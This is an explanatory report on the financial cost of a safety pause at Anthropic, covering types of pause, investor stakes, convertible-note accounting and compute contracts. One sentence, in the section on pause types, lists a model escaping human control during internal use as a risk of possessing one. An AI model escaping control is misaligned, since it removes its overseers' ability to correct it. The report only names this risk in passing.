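# What a pause would cost Anthropic: its investors, compute contracts and revenue growth

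## What would count as a pause at Anthropic, and why would it cost money?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then write, answer questions and produce code on request. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, founded it with five colleagues. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after a record $81 billion offering, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

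Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors.

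Anthropic also says, more loudly than most AI companies, that AI may be moving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can catch up. Anthropic (2023) had made a firmer commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a developer that stops alone lets less careful rivals set the pace. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps firm commitments to delay only for situations that depend on what competitors are doing.

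The cost of a pause would depend heavily on which activity Anthropic stopped.

### How a frontier AI company earns and spends

A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Building one starts with pretraining, the longest stage, in which many thousands of specialised chips work through the training data. Shorter stages of training follow, then testing, before the company can sell the model. Once the model is on sale, the company pays for computing power (compute) again, to run the model whenever a customer sends a request. This is called serving, or inference. Daniela Amodei, quoted in R&D World, described training and serving together as "a really big upfront cost".

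*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives figures from the company's registration document for the first half of 2026. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion. It used $2.4 billion of compute to serve customers and $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure for research and development on future models, so about four-fifths of the combined amount went on models that customers could not yet buy. On these numbers, running an existing model is very profitable, and most of the profit goes into building the next one.

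A model does not stay the best for long. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks (the standard tests of AI ability) halves in six to 12 months. Customers' costs of switching supplier last longer, which gives the leader some protection, but little of it is contractual. Around 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

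Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of how quickly sales respond to model quality. Revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, after growing roughly 150% the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', though he mentions claims that AI use also dips in summer. If he is right about the cause, customers reacted within a single quarter, but sales still grew.

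### Four things called a pause

People use "pause" to mean at least four different decisions, so someone who says Anthropic could easily afford one may not mean the same decision as someone who says it would be ruinous.

The mildest kind of pause is a training delay, in which the company starts work on its next model later than planned. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model to January. The company loses no income at first, because its existing models stay on sale, but it still pays salaries and pays for any chips it has reserved for the training run. The loss comes months later, when the new model would have gone on sale. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats a shortage of compute as a limit on Anthropic's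 sales, so the company may even gain a little in the meantime if it can use the training chips to serve paying customers.

A company can delay pretraining and still improve its existing models with further training or better methods. Anthropic's 2023 promise covered more than pretraining, because it defined "scaling" as broadly increasing the capabilities of the company's systems, whether through more compute or better algorithms.

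A withheld release comes later, after the company has trained the model. The company keeps it off the market, perhaps to test it further or to build better protection against misuse. By then it has spent nearly all the money needed to build the model. It can save only the cost of the compute that serving the model would have used, and its contracts may not allow even that. Older models still bring in income, but the new one does not, so income falls short of the company's plans from the intended release date. The company never recovers some of that income, because a model released six months late faces stronger competitors than it would have faced on time.

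Delaying training therefore looks better financially than finishing a model and not releasing it, but the choice also affects safety. Anthropic's 2023 policy separated the risks of using a model, such as a customer asking it for help with a weapon, from the risks of merely possessing one, such as theft or the model escaping human control during internal use. Withholding a release deals with most of the first group but does little about the second, which is why Anthropic tied the second group to decisions about training.

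Withdrawal means taking a model off sale when customers already depend on it. It loses money fastest because customers who pay by use stop paying the same day, while the company still owes for the capacity it had reserved to serve them. How much it loses depends on whether customers drop back to an older Claude model or go to a competitor. Those who go may not return, because they would face switching costs again. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's policy, points out that a government order suspended two of the company's models in June 2026. Such an order stops the same income, although it is not a pause in the sense used here, which is a deliberate decision by Anthropic for safety reasons. The 2023 promise did not cover withdrawal. Anthropic wrote that its commitments primarily concerned future models and did not alter current uses of Claude.

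The last of the four decisions is to stop frontier development entirely, with no date for starting again. Anthropic would keep selling its existing models, and if it could also stop paying for research, it would look very profitable for a while. On the figures for the first half of 2026, it would have had $16.28 billion of revenue against $2.4 billion of serving compute, plus staff and other costs. In practice the profit would be much smaller, because Anthropic has already signed for the computing power that its future models were to use. Rivals' models would then pull ahead and customers would leave, over perhaps a year or two if PitchBook's half-life is about right. A full stop would also mean giving up on AI that helps to build better AI. Mowshowitz reads the registration document as resting the whole business on that goal, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does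 not reach it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects this last option for now. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic can therefore delay a training run without contradicting its chief executive's stated opposition to a pause, because he opposes a full stop but accepts a delay.

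All four decisions cost more if Anthropic takes them alone. In a unilateral pause, rivals carry on and customers can switch to a better product. If every leading developer paused together, far fewer customers would have a reason to leave, although Anthropic would still have to pay for unused computing power. Anthropic's own proposals lean towards a joint pause. In June 2026 it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

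### Why a short delay can be expensive

The owners' stakes, the fixed contracts for computing power and the need for growth all make a pause more expensive. These pressures are easier to follow in a small invented example than in Anthropic's own accounts.

Suppose a lab sells one model, which brings in $100 million a month. It also spends $100 million a month, $90 million on compute and $10 million on staff. It plans to release a new model in January, and expects monthly sales to then grow by $10 million every month that year. Counting on that growth, it has signed a contract that raises its compute bill to $150 million a month from July. The contract is take-or-pay, so the lab owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Then, in December, the lab decides to delay the new model by three months for extra safety tests.

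| | Released on time | Three months late, no customers lost | Three months late, sales falling $5m a month during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales over the year | $1,980m | $1,650m | $1,485m |
| Costs over the year | $1,560m | $1,560m | $1,560m |
| Surplus or deficit | +$420m | +$90m | −$75m |
| Sales in June | $160m | $130m | $115m |
| Run-rate revenue in June | $1.92bn | $1.56bn | $1.38bn |
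| Value of the lab at 20 times run-rate revenue | $38.4bn | $31.2bn | $27.6bn |

In the middle column, the lab keeps all its customers and then grows exactly as fast as it had hoped, but it still loses $330 million of sales. Only $60 million of that is lost during the three-month wait. The other $270 million is lost afterwards, at $30 million a month, because the lab stays three months behind its plan for the rest of the year. The delay is expensive because the lab needs to grow, and a company that expected flat sales would have lost nothing.

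The compute contract makes the delay more expensive. Without the delay, the invented lab would have had $170 million of sales in July to cover $160 million of costs. With the delay, it has $140 million of sales. Putting off the larger compute bill by three months as well would have saved $180 million, more than half of what the delay cost, but the contract is take-or-pay, so the lab owes the money whether or not it uses the compute. Anthropic has the same problem on a much larger scale. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion of computing contracts in the registration document and reports that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of them by value. Anthropic told investors that to generate the cash for these commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

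The sums are even larger for Anthropic's owners. Investors often value a young company by its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, such as one month's sales times twelve. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $47 billion in late May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The company actually earned about a third of that $47 billion in the whole first half of 2026. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, or roughly 20 times its run-rate revenue, and the table uses the same multiple. At 20 times, a delay that costs the lab $330 million in sales reduces the value of its shares by $7.2 billion.

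The last figure in the table is the least certain because it depends largely on what investors expect after a pause. If they believed the pause had only delayed the lab's sales by three months, they should mark the lab down by much less. But they might also cut the multiple if they expected more delays, and the loss would then exceed $7.2 billion.

The right-hand column adds the effect of rivals, with sales falling by only $5 million a month while the lab waits, which turns a year's surplus into a deficit. A lab with no savings would then have to borrow or raise new money. Anthropic would not, at least for a while. Tully reports that it already held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its shares went on sale.

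A delay can also hold up a milestone tranche, the part of a promised investment that the investor pays only if the company meets agreed targets. If an investor had promised the invented lab another $500 million on condition that its monthly sales reached $150 million by the end of June, the lab would have qualified in May with an on-time release. With the delay, it reaches that level in August at the earliest and loses the money in the same summer that its compute bill rises. The effect of a delay depends on the target, however. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary on the company's finances, describes a credit facility from Amazon that opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Amazon has to meet those milestones, so a late Claude model would not by itself cut Anthropic off from the loan.

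## Who owns Anthropic, and what would they stand to lose?

Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025. Fourteen months later, the company sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its earlier owners sold very little then, so most of their gain still depends on the share price, and they would lose some of it if a pause frightened investors.

### How the valuation rose

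AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) collects Anthropic's announcements of its private funding rounds, which young companies label by letter. The table adds the initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public. The run-rate in the IPO row is third-quarter revenue times four.

| Date | Event | Money raised | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
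| 2 September 2025 | Series F | $13bn | $183bn | just over $5bn | about 37 |
| 12 February 2026 | Series G | $30bn | $380bn | $14bn | 27 |
| 28 May 2026 | Series H | $65bn | $965bn | $47bn | 20.5 |
| 18 November 2026 | IPO | $118bn | about $1.5tn | $67bn | 22 |

Between the first of these rounds and the one in May, Anthropic's valuation rose fivefold and its run-rate revenue ninefold. Investors were paying less for each dollar of sales, so the company became more valuable only because its sales grew so fast. Anything that slows sales, including a pause, therefore threatens the main source of the owners' gains.

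Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was strong enough for it to sell 980 million at $83, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that public buyers had paid $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. The $81 billion in press accounts from the first day of trading left out the shares the banks bought under their option.

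Companies that supply Anthropic with computing power bought $26.0 billion of its shares alongside the IPO, as the press had reported they would. According to Anthropic's closing notice, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought a total of 313 million non-voting shares at $83 each.

The $1.5 trillion valuation includes shares that Anthropic has not issued yet. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company, which implies about 13.3 billion shares in total. At the IPO price of $83, those shares were worth $1.1 trillion. *Anthropic Prices Nasdaq IPO at $83 for $1.5T Valuation* (Basis Desk, 2026) describes the $1.5 trillion figure as fully diluted, meaning it also counts shares that lenders, staff and others have a right to receive later.

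The share price has moved a lot since. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). The following week they fell as low as $73.85, below the IPO price (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). They then recovered and closed at $119.68 on 3 December, the latest price in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

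At $119.68 each, the existing shares are worth about $1.6 trillion. The fully diluted figure is nearly $2.2 trillion, about 32 times the run-rate in the table's last row. Sales have probably grown since September, so the true multiple is lower, but shareholders still seem to be paying more for future growth than they were in May. Some analysts think they are paying far too much. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an October estimate by the research firm New Constructs that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion.

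### Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia

Amazon is the largest of the four. It has invested $18 billion, made up of $8 billion in convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and two $5 billion purchases of preferred stock in 2026. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts that price at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share for Amazon's notes, depending on the year. These low prices have made the notes very valuable. At the IPO price, Amazon's shares alone were worth about $161 billion.

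Amazon still holds unconverted notes, which would become roughly 1.54 billion more shares and raise its stake to 23.6%. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon can convert them only while it owns no more than 12% of Anthropic, and that it chose not to waive this limit for the IPO. Amazon already owns more than 12%, perhaps because the limit does not apply to its preferred stock, which also became ordinary shares at the IPO.

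Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, or 1.77 billion shares, worth $147 billion at the IPO price. It had invested about $23 billion before the IPO and spent another $10 billion in the suppliers' purchase. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reports that a contract caps Google's stake at 15%, so the company has little room to buy more.

Microsoft and Nvidia invested later and own much less. In November 2025 Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, at a valuation that Caproasia gives as $350 billion. If they paid in full at that valuation, Microsoft bought about 1.4% of the company and Nvidia about 2.9%, and Anthropic's later share sales have diluted both stakes. Nvidia also spent $10 billion in the suppliers' purchase. Microsoft spent at most $6 billion there, which is the combined total for the five buyers other than Google and Nvidia.

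Amazon and Google have already counted much of their gain as profit. While Anthropic was private, its shares had no daily price, so Amazon kept its preferred stock at the old value until a funding round set a new one, then booked the difference. Nolan reports a $12.3 billion increase after the February round. AllMind, quoting Amazon's quarterly report, gives a further $50.5 billion after the May round. Together these make up nearly all of the $62.9 billion that Lichtenberg says Amazon booked on private investments in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has reported a gain of $117 billion on its stake.

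Neither company received any cash from these increases. A pause in 2025 might not have affected Amazon's accounts until the next funding round. But now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, a fall in the price should reduce both companies' reported profits in the same quarter.

### Why Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion

The same convertible notes account for most of the $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. The loss was about five times the company's revenue for the period, but its actual spending was far below $80.7 billion.

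Suppose an investor lends Anthropic $1,000 on a note that converts into 198 shares at $5.05 each. If the share price rises to $83, those shares are worth about $16,400. Anthropic's accounts then show the note as a debt of that size and the extra $15,400 as a loss, although no money leaves the company. When the investor converts the note, the debt disappears and Anthropic issues the 198 shares.

Mowshowitz gives the same explanation for the loss and points out that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in those six months. By his count, investors had put $141 billion into the company before the IPO, and $131 billion of it remained. He adds that lenders have in effect already converted the notes, but Amazon has kept a large part of its notes, so more losses of this kind could follow if the share price keeps rising. The loss had grown to $104 billion by the end of September, and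 Oreskovic also attributes most of it to the notes.

The loss reflects a real cost to Anthropic's other shareholders, because every share that goes to a noteholder for $5.05 leaves them with a smaller part of the company. The size of the loss also depends partly on judgement. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Amazon's and Anthropic's filings and found that their valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

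Under this accounting, Anthropic would book a profit if a pause lowered its share price, because the notes would become a smaller debt. On Amazon's remaining notes alone, a 10% fall from the latest price would add about $18 billion to Anthropic's reported result for the quarter, even though its business would probably be doing worse. Revenue and cash are therefore much better guides to what a pause would cost.

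### Money promised but not yet paid

Amazon and Google have each promised Anthropic more money in installments tied to milestones. Only Google's milestones give Anthropic a direct reason to avoid a pause.

In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more through the credit facility tied to its own deliveries of computing capacity. Amazon used $5 billion of that in May, when it chose to join the Series H round, and $15 billion remains. The IPO left the arrangement in place but set its end date at May 2029, because Amazon's offer expires 30 months after a listing. A pause could delay this money if Anthropic asked Amazon to deliver chips later, because the money becomes available as Amazon makes those deliveries.

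Google promised up to $40 billion in the same month, $10 billion at once and $30 billion on milestones. Anthropic published the contracts with its registration document, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so nobody outside can work out how long a delay would make it miss one. Still, a pause that slowed sales for long enough could cost Anthropic this money.

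The IPO reduced the amount Google can withhold. *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, under the contract, any shares Google bought at the IPO would reduce the amount still available from its separate financing. Google bought $10 billion of shares. If the reduction is dollar for dollar, at most $20 billion still depends on milestones, and Anthropic already has the other $10 billion.

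Amazon and Google might therefore pay another $35 billion between them. Anthropic needs that money less than it did in April. It held at least $122 billion before the IPO, by Tully's count, and the IPO and the suppliers' purchase brought in another $117.6 billion before fees. A missed revenue target would cost it less than a tenth of that total.

### Suppliers who are also owners

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) finds that the same companies recur among Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and lenders. Google rents chips to Anthropic, sells Claude to its own cloud customers for a fee, and owns more than an eighth of the company. It also competes with Anthropic through its own model, Gemini. Amazon does all of this too, with a model family called Nova. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay rent on chips, and has also bought shares.

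When a business that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud starts using it more, Amazon keeps part of the payment. Anthropic needs more computing power to serve that customer, and may buy it from Amazon. If many customers do the same, Anthropic's sales grow, its share price rises and Amazon's stake gains value. Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Lichtenberg, citing Bloomberg, says the fees the cloud companies kept rose by $2.7 billion in the first half.

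A pause would reverse all of this, though not all at once. The share price could fall the same day. Fees would shrink over the following months if customers left. Payments for computing power would continue longest, because Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, however much it uses. The suppliers would lose this income only if Anthropic ran out of money, renegotiated, or ordered less in future.

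On paper, Google and Amazon now each have more at stake in their Anthropic shares than in their contracts with it. Google's contract is worth about $16.5 billion a year on average and Amazon's about $11 billion. At the latest price, a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would cut the value of each company's stake by more than $21 billion. Losing contract revenue would be more serious than losing the same amount on the shares, because the contracts pay cash, whereas Google and Amazon can wait for the share price to recover.

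If Anthropic paused alone, these companies would lose less than Anthropic would. If a customer switched from Claude to Gemini, Google would lose a little as a shareholder and gain as a competitor. Nvidia, AMD, Micron and TSMC sell to the whole industry, so they could sell more chips to the rivals that took Anthropic's customers. A joint pause would be much worse for the chipmakers because every large buyer might order less, whereas Anthropic would lose far more customers by pausing alone.

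Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that it would struggle to foresee the resulting conflicts of interest. Outsiders would also struggle to foresee them, because the companies' filings often don't match. Cape Fear Advisors counted eighteen supply, investment and hosting relationships across the 2026 filings of Anthropic and its partners, and found only four that both sides had named.

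### Founders and staff

Oreskovic expected the IPO to make billionaires of many employees and early investors, particularly the seven founders. The founders could lose most of their money in a pause and still control the company, because Anthropic gave them a special share that has 50.1% of the general votes and no financial value.

Staff had an earlier chance to sell some shares. Caproasia mentions an employee share sale that Anthropic was planning in February 2026 at a $350 billion valuation. Anyone who sold then probably received about a third of the IPO price. Those who kept their shares have gained a lot, but most have not yet been able to turn the gain into cash.

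Insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period of some months after an IPO when they cannot sell, so that they do not flood the market. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2 December 2026) lists the end of Anthropic's lock-ups among the events that could still push the share price down. A pause announced during a lock-up would hurt people who could not sell before the price fell. A short pause might do them little harm if the shares recovered before the lock-up ended. Staff would have most reason to object to a pause that began shortly before they were free to sell.

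Charities may end up with much of the gains. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all the founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Rijo lists a donation-matching agreement among the contracts Anthropic published. Two charities already own Anthropic shares and have given Amodei their votes.

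A founder who keeps the pledge would personally bear a fifth of any loss from a fall in the share price, and the causes they support would bear the rest. This weakens but does not remove the suspicion that the founders would avoid a pause to protect their own fortunes. A fifth of several billion dollars is still a lot of money, and people who believe their giving will do great good may be just as reluctant to see it shrink.

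### What a 10% fall in the share price would take

The table uses the closing price of $119.68 on 3 December, so a 10% fall lowers the value of each share by $11.97. The last column shows the amount each holder invested divided by the number of shares it received or could still claim.

| Holder | Shares | Value at $119.68 | Loss from a 10% fall | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, existing shares | 1.94bn | $232bn | $23.2bn | about $5, including notes |
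| Amazon, if it converted its remaining notes | 1.54bn more | $184bn | $18.4bn | as above |
| Google | 1.77bn | $212bn | $21.2bn | about $19 |
| Nvidia, IPO purchase only | 120m | $14.4bn | $1.4bn | $83 |
| AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC, IPO purchase only | 72m | $8.7bn | $0.9bn | $83 |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.13bn | $135bn | $13.5bn | $83 |

If Microsoft and Nvidia paid in full for their earlier investments at the February 2026 valuation, those stakes are now worth very roughly $25 billion and $50 billion, and a 10% fall would cost the companies another $2.5 billion and $5 billion respectively. The remaining 8 billion or so shares, which include these two stakes, belong mostly to venture capital firms, government investment funds, the founders, staff and charities. The owners of these shares would lose nearly $100 billion in a 10% fall, more than all the holders in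 the table combined.

This would leave most of the early owners with a smaller gain rather than a loss. The price would have to fall by about 84% before Google lost any of its own money, and by about 96% before Amazon did. Public buyers would start to lose money after much smaller falls, 31% for those who paid $83 and 7% for those who bought at the first trade on 19 November.

Many of these public buyers are ordinary savers. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). It is also about to join the Nasdaq-100 (*IPO-Absturz vergessen*, 2026), so funds that track the index will have to buy its shares, and more people will own them without having chosen to.

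A 10% fall would also be small compared with this share's recent swings. The price rose by about 62% from its low in late November to the close on 3 December, less than a fortnight later. A pause would have to lower the price for much longer than that before it changed what most holders could do with their money.

Anthropic itself would not have to return any of the $117.6 billion it has just raised, but a lower share price would hurt it later, when it wanted to sell more shares or had to offer new staff more of them to match the same pay.

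## What has Anthropic agreed to pay for computing power, and could it get out?

Anthropic has signed contracts worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing power and supporting infrastructure. The payments run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which takes the total from the version of the registration document Anthropic filed on 10 November. The cost of a pause depends heavily on how much of this money Anthropic could avoid paying.

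### Who Anthropic has to pay

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft from the 2 November version of the filing. The amount for Broadcom's leases comes from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Broadcom helps design and supplies Google's own AI chips, called TPUs.

Companies measure a data centre's capacity by how much electricity it can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The capacity figures are incomplete, partly because Anthropic blacked out some of them in the contracts it published.

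| Supplier | Amount | Period | Known capacity | Does Anthropic owe it even if it uses less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | over 1 GW in a deal reported in 2025 | Yes |
| Google and others, further TPU capacity | $125bn to $150bn (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | – | Depends on delivery, price and how Anthropic deploys it |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | – | Yes |
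| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | – | Yes, for capacity that Microsoft delivers |
| Broadcom, chip leases | $161.2bn | five-year leases | about 1.5 GW in one package | Probably |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | May 2026 into 2029 | over 300 MW at one site, plus more | Only until spring 2027 |
| Nscale and Lambda | about $85bn together | – | – | Partly, if the suppliers can find money and sites |

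If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, though Zinner mentions some adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach. It can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not yet delivered.

The SpaceX deal is looser. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The capacity included more than 300 MW at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, Verdict reports. The companies have since enlarged the deal. Zinner puts the bill at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects this month.

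SpaceX first told its investors that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. As The Information points out, it later added that it was guaranteed 180 days' revenue. The current agreements also bar either side from canceling during initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

Anthropic has smaller deals too. Cape Fear Advisors found a commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a supplier that Anthropic's prospectus does not name. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a deal with the chip-rental company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, and a 20-year lease of a 401 MW site in Kentucky from TeraWulf.

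### Why the published totals differ so much

Press accounts of the October filing gave totals for Anthropic's computing contracts that ranged from $389.9 billion to about $800 billion. Anthropic had left its own total blank, so reporters added up different sets of contracts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave one of the highest totals.

| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $389.9bn | Kahn | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX |
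| $441bn | Tully | The 70% of seven large contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel |
| $475bn | Kahn | The $389.9bn plus Nscale and Lambda |
| $630bn | Tully | All seven contracts, including chip leases |
| up to $750bn | Kahn | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
| about $800bn | Parekh, Mowshowitz | Probably the seven contracts plus the further TPU capacity |
| $900.9bn | Anthropic, 10 November | Signed purchase commitments and leases of every kind |

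Most of these can be worked out from the individual contracts. In October the minimums were $110.0 billion for Amazon, $114.5 billion for Google and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. With SpaceX's $120.5 billion, the total is exactly $389.9 billion. Kahn describes this as the least Anthropic has promised to these four suppliers, but the SpaceX figure is a maximum, and Anthropic will pay much less if either side ends that contract early.

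Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, presumably account for the other $85 billion of the $475 billion. Adding Broadcom's leases brings the total to about $636 billion, close to Tully's $630 billion and to the $637 billion in some other accounts. The further TPU capacity would raise the total to $761–786 billion, or roughly $800 billion. Kahn's $750 billion is harder to reproduce.

Two other counts fall in between. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up the deals known in September, before the filing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) appeared the day the filing came out.

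The $900.9 billion figure is the best total, because Anthropic supplied it and it covers the most contracts. But it may leave out the further TPU capacity, as Anthropic's table of obligations does. If so, the full amount is more than $1 trillion.

The part that Anthropic cannot escape matters more for a pause than the total. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses the 2 November filing, when the total was $895.4 billion. Of that, $213.8 billion came from contracts that one side could already end, or that could not start until the supplier had found money, buildings or permits, which leaves about $680 billion fixed. The paper lists SpaceX separately, so if the total counts SpaceX in full, leaving that deal early could reduce the fixed part to about $580 billion.

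### When the bills fall due

Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The table assumes that the larger figure includes the smaller one, as EconoTimes' wording suggests.

| Period | Amount | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $5.9bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $381bn | $9.8bn |
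| 2031 to 2045 | about $449bn | $2.5bn |

For comparison, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $3.3 billion a month. Its monthly bill should therefore roughly triple by the end of the decade, even if it signs no more contracts. The average falls after 2030 mostly because contracts expire, and Anthropic will almost certainly need to replace them if it is still growing.

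The filing's year-by-year table leaves out leases that have not started and contracts signed after September. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the table shows $5.2 billion for longer-term suppliers such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom in the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028. Including the omitted leases and contracts, Anthropic expects to pay these suppliers about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027.

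Anthropic can easily pay the first year's bills. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, somewhat more than Tully's earlier count, and November's share sales raised another $117.6 billion before fees. The total is about three and a half times what it owes in the first 12 months. If a pause began now, the payments due from late 2027 would be much harder to make than the first year's, because the monthly bill rises then and the lost revenue would have added up.

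### Why Anthropic signs years before it knows demand

A supplier needs a site, a power connection and chips before it can deliver computing power. Anthropic signed the Kentucky lease in July 2026 and will get the site in late 2027 and early 2028. It signed with Microsoft in November 2025 for capacity that started a year later. If Anthropic waited until customers wanted more of Claude, it would have little extra to sell them for a year or more.

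Suppliers often borrow to build, and a customer's firm promise to pay makes it easier for them to get a loan. In a take-or-pay contract, the customer takes on most of the risk that nobody will want the capacity, usually in return for a lower price.

Anthropic says short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, partly as a result of which its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48 cents to 58 cents for each dollar of revenue.

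Anthropic bought computing capacity late partly because it had underestimated its own growth. The Information describes a scramble for capacity after demand for Claude Code and Claude Cowork surprised the company. Overestimating growth could be worse, because Anthropic would then owe money for years on capacity it could not use.

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in, according to EconoTimes. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. He said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

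If Anthropic still plans so that it can pay its bills after a disappointing year, it should also be able to pay them after a pause that costs it the same amount of sales. But Amodei was speaking before Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX, and revenue has grown enormously since then, so it is hard to know whether these contracts are as cautious as he described.

### Chips that outside lenders buy for Anthropic

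Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre. Anthropic has avoided buying much of this equipment itself by having outside lenders buy chips and lease them to it.

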